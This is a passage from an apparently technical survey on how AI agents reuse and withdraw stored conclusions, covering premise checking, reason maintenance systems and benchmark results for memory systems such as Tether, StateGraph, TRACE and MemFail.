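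A simpler approach is to limit where a lesson can be reused. According to *Remembering Is Not Enough*, the 2026 paper *Scope Before You Persist* restricts a tested change to the family of tasks that produced it. This avoids some misuse, but it would also prevent the transfer between different kinds of programming that Kim and colleagues found useful.

### An applicability check for a software repair

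An agent can test the premises of a past solution without replaying whole tasks. In this invented example, a shop's checkout service sometimes got no answer from its payment provider within eight seconds. In February, an agent fixed this by having the service retry the request up to twice. In September, the refund service has the same problem with the same provider, and a search returns the February fix.

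The agent begins by listing the premises of the old repair and marking what it knows about each one now.

| Premise in February | Status for refunds | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The provider completes the request but answers slowly | Unknown | Nobody has looked at the refund records |
| Each request carries an ID, so the provider can recognise a repeat | Unknown | The agent hasn't read the refund code |
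| The provider ignores a repeated request with the same ID | Unknown | The February test covered payments only |
| A customer is waiting, so the service can't wait much longer | False | Refunds run overnight |
| The software library can resend requests | True | Both services use the same version |

The February record also shows that the agent considered waiting up to 60 seconds for an answer but rejected this option because customers would have left the checkout page.

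Next, the agent tests the unknown premises that could change its decision, starting with the easiest to check. The provider's records show that it completes slow refunds within 40 seconds. The refund code doesn't attach an ID to its requests, so the provider can't recognise a resent request as a repeat. Because the provider may still be processing the first request, resending it could pay the customer twice.

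The agent now has the same two options as the 1993 planner. It could make the failed premise true by adding IDs, but it would then have to test how the provider handles repeated refunds. Or it could revisit the original decision and choose a longer wait, since no customer is waiting and the reason for rejecting that option no longer holds. Waiting longer is better here because it requires changing only one setting and makes the remaining test unnecessary. If a refund still gets no answer after 60 seconds, the service should leave it for a person to check instead of sending it again.

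Editing the February solution directly would probably have copied the repeated requests into the refund service. That version could pass a quick test if the provider answered promptly.

The same procedure works for other past solutions:

1. **List the premises.** Include the reasons for rejecting alternatives. If the record has no premises, work them out from the trajectory and mark them as inferences.
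2. **Mark each premise true, false or unknown.** Use present evidence. A premise that was true in the old case is unknown until the agent has checked it in the new one.
3. **Test the unknown premises that matter.** Skip a test if neither result would change the decision.
4. **Decide what to do with the solution.** Reuse it if the premises it needs are true. Adapt it if the false ones affect only part of it. Discard it if the central idea depends on a false premise, or if adapting it would take longer than starting again.
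5. **Test the result against the new task.** Use the new task's own requirements, since a check remembered from the old task may miss what has changed.

Sometimes the agent has no safe way to check an important premise. If a mistake would be easy to undo, the agent can try the solution on a small scale. Otherwise it should treat the premise as false or ask someone who knows.

### What checking costs and what it misses

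Checking is worthwhile only if reuse would save enough work. Let F be the time needed to solve the problem from scratch, A the time needed to apply the old solution, C the time needed for the checks, and r the probability that the solution passes them. Trying the old solution first takes less time on average if

C + rA + (1 − r)F < F

which simplifies to

C < r(F − A)

Suppose producing a new solution takes 120 minutes, applying the old one takes 20, and the old one has a 60% chance of passing the agent's checks. Trying to reuse it saves time on average only if the checks take less than 60 minutes. If a new solution takes only 30 minutes, the checks must take less than six. As models get better at solving problems from scratch, there will be more tasks where the agent should ignore its old solutions.

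The formula slightly undervalues checking, because what the agent learns from a failed check may help with the new solution. It also assumes that the checks catch every problem. When a mistake could do serious damage, an individual test is worth running if the probability that the premise is false, multiplied by the harm from acting on it, outweighs the effort of running the test.

Finding a suitable case takes effort too. Veloso and Carbonell note that a longer search through memory may find a better match and so reduce later work, but at some point the search takes more work than it saves. Stocker describes the same problem in current systems that keep every case, where retrieving cases can take more effort than they are worth.

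Incomplete lists of premises are a harder problem. People tend not to record a condition that has always been true. The February agent might never have written down that requests carried an ID, because every request it had seen carried one. The September check would then have found nothing wrong with resending refunds.

Experts have the same difficulty. Carbonell and his colleagues interviewed naval specialists while building a system to diagnose fires on ships. The specialists were very poor at stating general rules for their decisions, and when a rule failed, they typically said they hadn't thought of that situation. They gave much fuller reasons when they watched simulated fires in slow motion and explained each decision as they made it. This supports recording premises during the work instead of asking for a general rule afterwards.

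Some conditions only become apparent after a failure. In another of Carbonell's examples, a planner that has successfully chosen a car for trips between American cities suggests driving from Boston to London. It learns from the failure that driving requires a land route. DiscernMem also uses cases where a rule did harm to learn when to avoid it. Learning from failures this way is acceptable in a simulation, but not when a failure means issuing duplicate refunds.

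An agent can find some missing conditions earlier by comparing the two situations without relying on the recorded premises. In the refund example, it could compare the code of both services, who is waiting for the result, and what happens if a request goes through twice. This comparison will turn up many irrelevant differences, so it makes most sense before actions that are hard to reverse. If the agent finds a condition that the old repair depended on, it should add that condition to the February record with the date and the evidence. The checkout service still uses that repair, which could fail there too if someone removes the IDs.

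## Withdrawing conclusions when their premises fail

Suppose an engineer removes the IDs from the checkout service in November, in a change whose description doesn't mention retries. The agent's memory still contains the conclusion "checkout can safely resend payment requests", which was true when the agent stored it, and no new record contradicts it. The agent should withdraw the conclusion, which means keeping the record but no longer treating the conclusion as established. To do that, it needs to know that the conclusion depended on the IDs.

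### Truth maintenance

Jon Doyle published a program for this problem in 1979 and called it a truth maintenance system. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, gives a simplified description. The program stores nodes, which usually stand for beliefs, and reasons, which connect them. A node is "in" if the program currently holds it and "out" if it doesn't. Each reason has the form

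(I, O, c)

and tells the program to hold c if every node in I is in and every node in O is out. The list O lets a conclusion depend on the absence of something.

An invented version of the supplier case has five nodes:

- P: policy requires a valid safety certificate
- V: the supplier has a valid certificate
- L: the supplier's insurance is too low
- R: don't buy from this supplier
- S: buy from the second supplier

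Three reasons connect them:

({P}, {V}, R)

({L}, {}, R)

({R}, {}, S)

The table shows what the program holds as the facts change.

| | P | V | L | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | in | out | in | in | in |
| May: the supplier renews its certificate | in | in | in | in | in |
| July: the supplier raises its insurance | in | in | out | out | out |

In May, the certificate no longer counts against the supplier, but R stays in because the insurance is still too low. In July, R loses its last support, so both R and S go out. A conclusion that is out lacks support but isn't necessarily false. The second supplier may still be the better choice, but the agent would have to decide that afresh.

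The program also requires every accepted belief to have a non-circular chain of reasons leading back to basic premises. This is useful for agents because their past outputs can become evidence. If an agent considers a supplier unreliable only because of its own earlier rejections, and it made those rejections only because it considered the supplier unreliable, the program accepts neither the belief nor the rejections.

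Doyle's program doesn't interpret the meaning of its nodes, so it can't check whether a certificate is valid. It only determines which conclusions to hold, given the premises and reasons it receives. "Truth maintenance" was therefore a misleading name, and Doyle changed it to "reason maintenance" in 1980, as he notes in *Reasoned Assumptions and Rational Psychology*.

Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) takes a different approach. Beside each conclusion, it records every minimal set of assumptions that would support it. If N is the assumption that the supplier has no valid certificate, the entry for R is

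{P, N}, {L}

The agent can immediately tell that R still holds if the certificate is renewed, but would fail if the supplier also raised its insurance. It can compare these situations without switching any nodes in or out. However, the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of assumptions.

### Whether anyone can keep track of reasons

Doyle's program follows what philosophers call a foundations theory, in which a rational person holds a belief only if they have a satisfactory reason for it. In a coherence theory, people keep a belief, wherever it came from, as long as it fits with their others, and they change their beliefs as little as possible when they learn something new.

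Gilbert Harman, in *Change in View* (1986), objected that people don't keep track of their justifications and couldn't, because there are too many. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia have forgotten how they learned it, and a strict foundations theory seems to require them to give up the belief. Peter Gärdenfors added that tracking reasons takes too much computation and is unnecessary if people can rank their beliefs by how reluctant they are to give them up, a property he called epistemic entrenchment.

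Doyle replies that the two theories differ less than their supporters suppose. His program also keeps changes small when it gains or loses a reason, although it only approximates the smallest possible change. A ranking detailed enough to recover the reasons would take at least as much work to update as the reasons themselves. He concludes that recording reasons is the most direct way to make a coherence theory work on a computer. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* (1994) later argued that the theories are mathematically equivalent. In *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, Pollock and Gillies still hold that an account of revision must include the arguments that support beliefs, as well as the beliefs and their logical relations.

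The equivalence does little to help an agent that reads ten records at a time. A perfect reasoner that knew how the checkout service worked would notice that "the requests carry no IDs" conflicts with "resending is safe", but an agent can only notice this if the relevant records are in its context window at the same time.

Harman's objection is weaker against software than against people, because a program can store a link between two records in a few dozen bytes. But most existing notes have no recorded reasons, and an agent that dropped them all would lose rules it still needs. An agent should therefore treat a missing reason as unknown, and withdraw a conclusion only when a recorded premise has failed.

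### A revoked key and a library

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies Doyle's idea to agents that publish software, datasets and other objects. In one of its simulated histories, a user asks an assistant to verify a library called grouse v2. According to a document in the conversation, grouse uses a model, aspen v3, which relies on a signing key, onyx v4. All three pass, and the assistant's memory records the results. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions a revocation notice that names only onyx v4. Six sessions after that, the user asks the assistant to publish grouse v2. The assistant finds the record that grouse passed and publishes it without checking.

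An object passes at time t only if nothing is wrong with the object itself and everything it rests on also passes:

passₜ(v) = ownₜ(v) ∧ passₜ(u₁) ∧ passₜ(u₂) ∧ …

Here u₁, u₂ and so on are the objects that v rests on directly, and own is true unless v itself has failed. After the notice,

pass(onyx v4) = false

pass(aspen v3) = true ∧ false = false

pass(grouse v2) = true ∧ false = false

The library and the model both now fail, although nobody has found a fault in either. R still held because the insurance problem also supported it, but a second support can't help here because this rule requires every part to pass.

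The assistant can't avoid the mistake by reading its memories more carefully, and a better model would face the same problem. Suppose two memory stores are identical except that one contains the revocation of onyx. A request to publish grouse retrieves the same records from both, none of which concerns onyx, so the assistant will make the same decision in both cases. Publishing grouse is unsafe if onyx was revoked, and holding it back is unnecessary if it wasn't, so either decision is wrong in one case. The assistant can be right in both only by running the check again, which is the work that memory was supposed to save.

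### How Tether uses the missing link

Wang and colleagues' solution, Tether, relies on a difference in timing. When the assistant first verifies grouse, the conversation usually shows what grouse rests on. By the time the key fails, that information is long out of view. Tether therefore stores the links early and uses them later:

1. After each session, a language model writes memory records. For each verdict, it also lists the exact versions that the verdict rests on.
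2. Before a new request, ordinary code follows these links through the whole store. It treats a version as bad if its own verdict is "false" or unknown, or if the store mentions a higher version of the same object.
3. If a passing verdict rests on a bad version, directly or through other objects, the code shows the assistant "null" instead of "true". This means that no passing verdict currently stands, so the assistant should check again. The stored record doesn't change.

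The assistant never sees the links. Following them takes about 0.07 milliseconds per request and requires no model call.

To test this, Wang and colleagues built FALLOUT, a generator of long simulated histories about software, research and manufacturing. The main test had 60 simulated worlds and 720 requests to publish a total of 2,903 objects. A simulated user wrote the messages without being told what the experiment was testing. Every memory system received the same histories. The assistant was OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, which was instructed to reuse what memory already established and check only the rest.

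The comparison includes a plain fact memory identical to Tether but without links. The second column covers only objects that failed because of something they depended on.

| Memory | Failing objects published, failure upstream | All objects published while failing | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the assistant checks everything | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Plain fact memory | 61.9% | 29.3% | 0.27 |
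| Mem0 | 42.2% | 22.7% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 4.3% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 5.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.63 |

The assistant published 4 of the 1,364 objects with an upstream failure when it used Tether, and 844 when it used the plain fact memory. With Tether, it made 2.54 checks per request, 37% fewer than the 4.05 it made when it checked everything. A-Mem and Graphiti were fairly safe mainly because the assistant rechecked most objects, even before anything had failed.

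The plain fact memory did worse as the failure became more distant. The assistant published 55% of failing objects one step from the failure and 71% of those three or more steps away. When memory wrongly showed a pass and the assistant ran no check, it published 645 of 657 objects if its context window contained nothing about the failed object, and 199 of 318 if the window did mention it. Even when the assistant and the model that wrote the memories could both see the entire store, the assistant published 25% of objects with an upstream failure. Having the relevant records in view helped, but the assistant often didn't connect them.

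Simpler remedies required more checks or missed failures. If the system withdrew every earlier verdict after any failure, the assistant was as safe as with Tether but made 32% more checks. The system could instead withdraw only verdicts on objects that shared a stored fact with the failed one. This worked for objects one step away from the failure, but the assistant still published about half of the failing objects further away.

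Wang and colleagues also tested two other ways of using the links. When they showed the assistant the upstream records without changing the verdicts, it made slightly fewer checks but published 2.6% of objects with an upstream failure and read 55% more text. When they permanently stored the withdrawn verdicts as "null", it published 2.0% of such objects, partly because the model that wrote later memories changed some of the verdicts back to "true". The reasons worked best when code used them to decide what the assistant saw. This fits Vahdat and Vaezipoor's finding that adding a reason to each command didn't improve compliance, since stored reasons can be useful even if the agent never reads them.

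### When Tether misses a link

The main test favoured Tether because users stated each dependency in the same message that asked for the check. Wang and colleagues also ran a 20-world version in which users could state the dependency and ask for the check in separate sessions.

| When the user stated the dependency | Links recorded | Failing objects published, failure upstream |
|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the check | 100% | 0.6% |
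| One session earlier | 84.0% | 9.4% |
| Two sessions later | 65.8% | 22.1% |

If the dependency came first, the model recorded the link only when its search for related memories returned that dependency. If the verdict came first, the model often stored the new dependency as a separate fact instead of adding it to the verdict. Almost all the errors came from missing links. The assistant published 1 of 370 failing objects when the chain of links was complete, and 40 of 81 when it wasn't.

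Small gaps matter more in long chains. If the system misses each link with probability p, a chain of d links is broken with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵈ

If each link independently has a 10% chance of being missing, a chain of two links is broken 19% of the time. When Wang and colleagues randomly removed 5%, 10% and 20% of the links, the assistant published 5.8%, 10.5% and 21.2% of the objects that had an upstream failure.

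Tether's performance also depends on the model that writes the memories. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as both writer and assistant, the rate was 30%, compared with 78% for the plain fact memory. Qwen often failed to record the original failure when the user mentioned it in passing. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the rate was 0.6%.

A further test used 24 real security advisories for libraries in the Go programming language. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for affected versions to be rechecked, the assistant published none of the downstream objects with Tether and 62% with the plain fact memory. When the user only mentioned the advisory in passing, the assistant published about two thirds of the affected versions themselves with either memory. Tether still blocked all the downstream objects, but only because the store already listed a newer version of each affected library. Without the rule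 about higher versions, the assistant published 54% of the downstream objects.

That rule can withdraw correct verdicts, since a newer version doesn't make the old one unsafe. In the main test, it withdrew 9.6% of the passing verdicts that were still correct, and it can withdraw the same verdict again even after a successful recheck. The researchers estimate that Tether saves resources only if a check uses more than about 5,400 tokens, although the threshold falls as the same memory serves more requests.

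Tether withdraws approvals but not rejections. This is sensible for publishing, where a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong refusal, but it would not lift the supplier ban after the certificate was renewed. Tether's links also point only to things that exist, which in Doyle's terms means it has a list I but no list O, so it couldn't record that a rejection depends on the absence of a valid certificate.

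The evidence for Tether is strong where users state dependencies clearly, although the same team built the system and the test. The researchers recommend checking everything when links may be missing and a single failure would be unacceptable.

### Finding dependencies nobody stated

People rarely list what their conclusions rest on. In an example from *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user is free on Friday afternoon, so an agent concludes that a 3pm review is feasible and prepares to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. The new message contradicts "free on Friday afternoon" but doesn't mention the review, so the agent may schedule it anyway.

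StateGraph has a language model look for possible dependencies in the history and test each one with a counterfactual question. For example, if the user were no longer free on Friday afternoon and everything else stayed the same, would the review still be feasible? If not, the dependency is strict. It is weak if the premise contributes to the conclusion but the conclusion would hold without it, and there is no dependency if the two only share a subject.

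When a premise fails and nothing else supports the conclusion, StateGraph withdraws the conclusion if it depended strictly on that premise and marks it as uncertain if it depended weakly. If the purchasing agent had learned about the supplier's low insurance after recording the certificate problem, StateGraph should keep the rejection when the certificate is renewed and attach it to the insurance instead.

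Wang and colleagues tested StateGraph on 50 cases they wrote. The main score, Impact-F1, combines the share of the system's withdrawals that were correct with the share of necessary withdrawals it made. StateGraph scored 79.5%, compared with 64.3% for their own version of CUPMem, a system that revises stored facts as new information arrives. When the researchers removed the search for other support, StateGraph's score fell to 68.2%, and its rate of unnecessary withdrawals rose from 5.2% to 21%. These changes are the best evidence here that an agent needs Doyle's rule about second supports as well as his links.

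The benchmark is too small to show how well StateGraph would work elsewhere. StateGraph's first step found only 62.5% of the true dependencies, and the researchers didn't record how many runs they made. Human annotators agreed only moderately on the type of dependency (a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so a model can't be expected to get every disputed case right.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, avoid this difficulty by supplying the dependencies. Each of their 100 cases has a chain of three memories, and the benchmark gives the system the links between them. The system marks a replaced fact as superseded, marks a claim that rested on it as needing verification, and keeps any decision based on that claim for historical questions only. They acknowledge that, because the links are given, correct labels show only that the software follows them. Removing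 the labelling step raised the number of wrong final answers from 3 to 11 out of 300, which wasn't statistically significant.

Yiqi Wang is the first author of the papers on Tether, StateGraph and PACMI. Each paper tests its system on a benchmark by the same team, so their results don't independently confirm one another.

### From noticing a change to acting on it

An agent may notice that a conclusion has lost its support but still not find the right replacement. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures these two steps separately. In its main example, an assistant keeps a list of a user's important contacts, defined as people with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period. The user then changes the definition, so the old list may be wrong even though no calendar entry has changed.

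The share of changed values that the assistant gets right is

(1 − m)r + ma

where m is the share of changes the memory misses, r is the share of recalculated values that are right, and a is the share of the remaining values that are right anyway. With the model Qwen3.5-9B, a memory that noticed no changes got 7.5% of the values affected by such definitions right. A memory that noticed nearly all of them and asked the model for new values got 6.7%. Noticing the change was useless because the model calculated the new values so badly.

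None of the four open-weight models got more than 25% of these recalculated values right, while exact calculation in code got at least 91% right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 91.8% when it received every relevant record, but used up to 44,357 tokens for a single value. After withdrawing a conclusion, an agent should therefore rerun the original check or calculation where possible, instead of asking a model to guess the new answer. FALLOUT doesn't test this step, because its checking tool always gives the right result.

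Xu and colleagues also tested a memory that monitored only the records the model had cited for each value. It missed 16.9% of the changed values after ordinary revisions to the records and 32.4% after a change of definition. Most of these misses involved records that became relevant only after the model had calculated the value. A link to the expired certificate has the same weakness, because the renewal arrives as a new record. The review trigger in the full supplier record avoids this by checking for any valid certificate, which serves the same purpose as Doyle's list O.

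An agent that knows the new fact may still fail to use it. *STALE* contains 400 scenarios and tests each outdated memory with three kinds of question. The first asks for the current fact, which for the supplier might be whether its certificate is valid. The second wrongly assumes the old fact, as in asking who should replace the supplier now that its certificate has lapsed. The third requires the agent to apply the new fact without a reminder, for example when asked what to order for June. Models that recognised an outdated memory often failed to act on the update, and they tended to accept questions that assumed the old fact. The memory system LightMem failed the third kind of question in 78.6% of cases where it had retrieved the new evidence.

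*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that leaves a team and later returns. While it is away, the others replace a hotel booking, but the agent's saved itinerary still lists the old one. TRACE compares the agent's memories with everything that changed in its absence. A language model looks for changes that may have removed a memory's basis, then checks each suspected case separately. TRACE restores a memory only if the agent is permitted to use it and the memory is current, applies to the task, and has a recorded source.

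One part of *STALE* tests cases where new information undermines an old memory only indirectly. On that part, TRACE was 18.5 to 27.5 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative in the main comparison, depending on the model, but it used about 2.3 times as many tokens. In a separate comparison on a subset, CUPMem scored 80.6% and TRACE 58.9%, but CUPMem used four times as many tokens. TRACE gave no consistent benefit on a benchmark where updates explicitly replaced old facts, so developers probably don't need anything this elaborate for simple replacements.

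Xiong and colleagues make a good case for measuring both how often an agent accepts outdated memories and how often it rejects valid ones. In another test, an agent that restored all its old memories accepted the outdated ones along with the valid ones. An agent that started with an empty memory rejected both, yet answered about 96% of questions correctly with two of the three models. TRACE made 93% to 98% of the valid information available and rejected at least 98% of the invalid information.

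The table compares the six approaches. Their scores aren't comparable with one another.

| System or benchmark | Where the dependencies come from | What it measures | What it doesn't test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether, on FALLOUT | Users state them in conversation | Failing objects published, and checks made | Dependencies that a model must infer |
| PACMI | The benchmark supplies them | Labels on memories, and answers to questions | Finding the dependencies |
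| StateGraph | A model infers them from the history | Whether the right conclusions lose their status | What the agent does next |
| TRACE | A model compares old memories with later changes | Valid memories kept, and invalid ones rejected | Agents with no saved record of what they knew when they left |
| MemShift | Exact rules define them | Changes noticed, and new values that are right | Vague definitions and real records |
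| STALE | The model under test has to recognise them | Whether a model knows the new fact, resists the old one and acts on the change | Several linked updates in a row |

### A changed world, a wrong record and a lost authority

Before withdrawing a conclusion, the agent should determine what kind of change occurred. *Your Memory API Is Lying to Your Agent*, an essay by a software writer, distinguishes supersession, where the world changed, from correction, where the record was always wrong. In a third case, which is easier to miss, the record is still true but no longer governs the decision. The essay calls this "invalidation", but "loss of authority" is clearer because other researchers use "invalidation" for every kind of withdrawal.

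| What happened | In the supplier case | Was the March rejection sound? | What else to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersession | The supplier renewed its certificate in May | Yes | Conclusions that still rely on the old certificate |
| Correction | The registry had published another company's expiry date | No, although it was reasonable on the evidence | Everything that relied on the date, including past orders |
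| Loss of authority | The company moved these purchases to a department with its own rules | Yes | Future decisions that would apply the old department's policy |

A correction requires the most work because it affects past decisions as well as future ones. After a renewal, the agent only needs to change what it does next. If the expiry date was wrong from the start, the company may owe the supplier an apology, and someone should check whether other rejections relied on the same registry entry.

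A memory system that overwrites the old value can't support these different responses. Databases have long been able to store both the period when a fact was true and the time when the system recorded it. With both, a later reader can see that the agent acted on the best information it had on 11 March, even if someone corrected that information in June.

People may not fill in this information even when a system has a place for it. In an example from *Your Memory API Is Lying to Your Agent*, a developer found that none of the 152 memory notes or 59 documents in his own system had validity dates or links to replacements, although the system could store both. Even when a store does link an old record to its replacement, a search may return both records without the link, according to the essay.

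### Why withdrawn conclusions stay on file

An agent should keep a record of a conclusion after its premise has failed, because people will still ask about the past. If a user has moved from Sydney to San Francisco, the agent should stop recommending restaurants in Sydney, but it still needs to remember Sydney to answer "Where did I live before?" If an auditor asks why the agent rejected the supplier in March, the agent needs to cite the certificate record it used then, even though it no longer relies on that record.

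A conclusion may also become valid again. If the supplier's new certificate is suspended in August, the old objection applies again, and the agent can reuse its earlier analysis. Doyle's program can bring a node back in because it keeps the reasons for it. Tether keeps the original verdict and works out its current status at each request, so a verdict can become valid again once everything it depends on is sound.

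If a system keeps withdrawn records, an agent may reuse them by mistake or derive the same faulty lesson from them again. Any search that returns a withdrawn record must therefore also show that it was withdrawn. TRACE keeps rejected records in an audit store that the returning agent can't use as a basis for action, which is safer than relying on the agent to heed a label.

Personal data is an important exception, because someone who withdraws consent for an assistant to use their records may object to it keeping the old conclusions as history. Xu and colleagues found that every stored memory they measured still revealed derived information after a user had withdrawn consent. Deleting the original records isn't enough if the agent has already drawn conclusions from them, but dependency links can help software find and delete those conclusions too.

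## Testing whether stored reasoning helps or harms

Storing the reasons for decisions didn't help in Vahdat and Vaezipoor's test, but that test mostly involved rules that still held. Reasons should matter most when a rule no longer holds, so a fair test of whether a company's purchasing agent should store them has to include such cases.

### Four groups and three kinds of task

The test gives the same agent the same tasks with four different memories:

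1. No memory.
2. Outputs only, such as "Do not buy these parts from this supplier."
3. Outputs with rationale. The same sentence continues "because its safety certificate has expired and company policy requires one for these parts".
4. Full trajectories, including the registry lookup and everything else the agent read.

The difference between groups 2 and 3 measures the value of the reasons, as long as nothing else differs. The tester should therefore write the records for group 3 first, then delete the reasons to produce the records for group 2. If a model wrote two separate sets of notes, their wording and scope would differ too.

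| Kind of task | Example | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the memory's scope | Reorder the same parts while the certificate is still out of date | Choose another supplier |
| Just outside it | Order cardboard boxes, which need no certificate | Consider the supplier |
| Changed premise | Reorder the same parts after the supplier renews its certificate | Consider the supplier |

Some of the changes should be false leads, such as a new certificate that covers only the supplier's other factory. Otherwise an agent that dropped every rule at the first sign of change would get a perfect score on the third kind of task.

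Reasons will probably help with the second and third kinds and may slightly hurt results on the first, where an agent can reason its way out of following a valid rule. An overall average could hide both effects, so the tester should report each kind separately.

No published study seems to have run this whole comparison. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) uses three similar groups for an agent that runs machine learning experiments: no earlier context, a summary of past trials, and a summary with the reasons for failures. The comparison is meant to check whether the agent's behaviour changes, and the paper doesn't claim that any format is better in general.

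### Keeping the comparison fair

A full trajectory is much longer than a note, and its length alone could help or hurt. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to control for this. They stored pages that a web agent had visited as original text, short summaries or structured records. The originals averaged 9,228 tokens and the summaries 323. A model then answered factual questions with and without each memory, alongside the same four unrelated pages. The model that wrote the memories never saw the questions.

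In one version, the researchers padded the shorter memories with more unrelated pages so that every condition had the same total length. When the page contained the answer, the original text raised accuracy by 35 percentage points, the summary by 4 and the structured record by 1. The original text's advantage therefore came from its content, probably because the summaries had often dropped the answer. The test covered factual recall, while the structured format was meant for lessons about procedures, so the result doesn't show that decision records are useless. On two coding benchmarks, even the original text made no measurable difference.

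For groups 2 and 3, the tester can replace each deleted reason with a neutral sentence of the same length, such as one giving the supplier's address, because almost any added text changes some answers. When Yang and colleagues paired memories with randomly chosen questions, 11.8% of the wrong answers became right and 14.5% of the right answers became wrong. Some of those memories contained the answer, so the effect of irrelevant text alone is probably smaller.

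All four groups should also run at the same time. When Yang and colleagues sent the same 1,124 no-memory requests again a day later, 82 scores changed.

Finally, the agent should reason as much in the test as it will in real use. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found that keeping a small model's earlier reasoning cut rule violations from about 5 to 1.5 per 100 decisions when the model acted without thinking first, but helped much less when it thought before acting. The experiment tested reasoning from earlier in the same task, but reasoning from past sessions could show the same pattern.

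### What recall scores leave out

Developers often advertise memory systems by their recall scores. LongMemEval has 500 questions about long chat histories, including some about facts that have changed. Mem0's *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* reports a score of 94.4 on LongMemEval, though the company warns that independent results can differ widely. The broader MemoryAgentBench covers retrieval, learning from examples, understanding long texts and selective forgetting.

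A high score on such a benchmark shows that a system can answer questions about its history, but not that an agent will act on what it remembers. In FALLOUT, for instance, the assistant often published failing objects when it used Mem0, although Mem0's own benchmark score may come from a different version of Mem0 than the one used there.

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested whether an agent acts on the latest value in its memory. In one session, a simulated customer and the agent agree on a refund. The amount changes in a later session, and the agent has to pay the new amount in another. Across this and two similar settings, similarity search placed the latest value in the agent's context window in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The search often returned the old value too, with nothing to show which was current. Systems that overwrote old values were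 more reliable.

Longer tasks are harder still. MemoryArena tests agents on linked tasks where later steps depend on earlier ones. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026) reports that MemoryLake had the highest average success rate, at 20.5%, and the next best system averaged 13.6%. No system completed any of the travel tasks.

Recall scores can also give systems credit for using outdated memories. When *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) penalised this, systems with equal recall received different scores and their ranking changed.

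Recall is a reasonable measure when the task is to repeat a fact. In *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a small model answered correctly 71% to 75% of the time when it received the required fact, so recall predicted accuracy well. Deciding whether to resume buying from a supplier requires more than repeating a fact.

Even a score based on actions can penalize behavior that a real company might prefer. With the full history available, the three models in Mishra and Mishra's main test completed every refund whose amount had changed. Claude Opus 4.8, which was not one of the three, completed 75% of them. It quoted the right amounts, but sometimes asked for a supervisor's approval because the only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had claimed. The benchmark counted these requests as failures. A tester should decide beforehand when asking for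 approval is the right answer.

### Finding the step that failed

A wrong decision doesn't reveal whether the agent lost the reason, couldn't find it or ignored it. Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, separate these possibilities. They gave four memory systems short invented texts, asked questions about them, and had a judge model make four checks in order:

1. Does the store contain any trace of the fact? If not, storage failed.
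2. Did the important details survive? If not, the summary failed.
3. Did the search return them? If not, retrieval failed.
4. Did the model use them correctly? If not, its reasoning failed.

In one case, Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher "only when she is physically in her hometown". The question is whether she would write one from a coastal resort far from where she grew up. The search returned a memory that she writes "only during certain visits to places", and the model answered "maybe" when it should have answered "no".

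This was a retrieval failure, because the judge found that the store as a whole still contained enough to recover the hometown condition, even though the summary seems to have lost it. Storing the condition in the same entry as the postcard habit would probably have prevented the failure. Two other cases failed at different steps.

| Failure | What the system had to remember | What happened | Likely remedy |
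|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Thorne builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10 | The notes mentioned motivation but lost the number | Keep exact conditions |
| Retrieval | Amara writes only from her hometown | The search returned a vaguer entry | Keep the condition beside the behaviour |
| Reasoning | Marek gives his carved coin only to friends of at least seven years | The model saw the rule, learned of an eight-year friendship, and answered "probably" | Change the model or its instructions |

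For comparison, Garg and colleagues stored whole conversations without summarising them. This did best on questions about conditions and worst on questions that required several scattered facts. Using a stronger model to write the memories rarely helped.

The diagnoses aren't always clear. In one example, the store recorded that Pixel the pet watches birds from a windowsill but lost the condition that it must be the kitchen windowsill. The paper calls this a storage failure, although by its own rules it should be a summary failure. The judge matched human labels on the type of error 98.4% of the time, but the sample contained no reasoning failures, so this result doesn't show how well the judge recognises them.

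*VehicleMemBench* (2026) uses a simpler check, comparing an agent that relies on its own memory with one that receives the correct memory directly. If the purchasing agent still rejects the supplier when given the correct record, improving the search won't help.

### When memory is worth having

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, measure a memory by the losses it prevents in later decisions. Let R*(M) be the lowest average loss that any permitted way of using memory M could achieve, and R(π, M) the average loss of a particular agent π. Then

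V*(M) = R*(∅) − R*(M)

V_π(M) = R(π, ∅) − R(π, M)

where ∅ means an empty memory. The first value is what the memory could be worth and the second is what this agent gets from it, which may be negative.

In their example, an agent continues work on three linked projects. There is a probability of 1/2 that the first is finished and, independently, a probability of 1/2 that the second has a valid audit receipt. The third can go ahead only if both conditions are met. The penalty is 1/4 for a mistake about either of the first two projects and 1/2 for a mistake about the third.

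Without memory, the lowest possible average loss is 3/8. With the full history, it is zero. A memory that records only whether the first project is finished could reduce the loss to 1/4, an improvement of 1/8. But if the agent falls back on "no" for all three projects whenever a fact is missing, its loss stays at 3/8 and the memory doesn't help. Improving either the memory or how the agent uses it would reduce the loss.

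Lin and colleagues also prove a result about keeping a route back to the source, such as a link to the original receipt. Let G be the expected reduction in loss from opening the source, c the cost of opening it, and c₀ the cost of keeping it available. If the agent can decide whether to open it after seeing the task, the route is worth

E[max(G − c, 0)] − c₀

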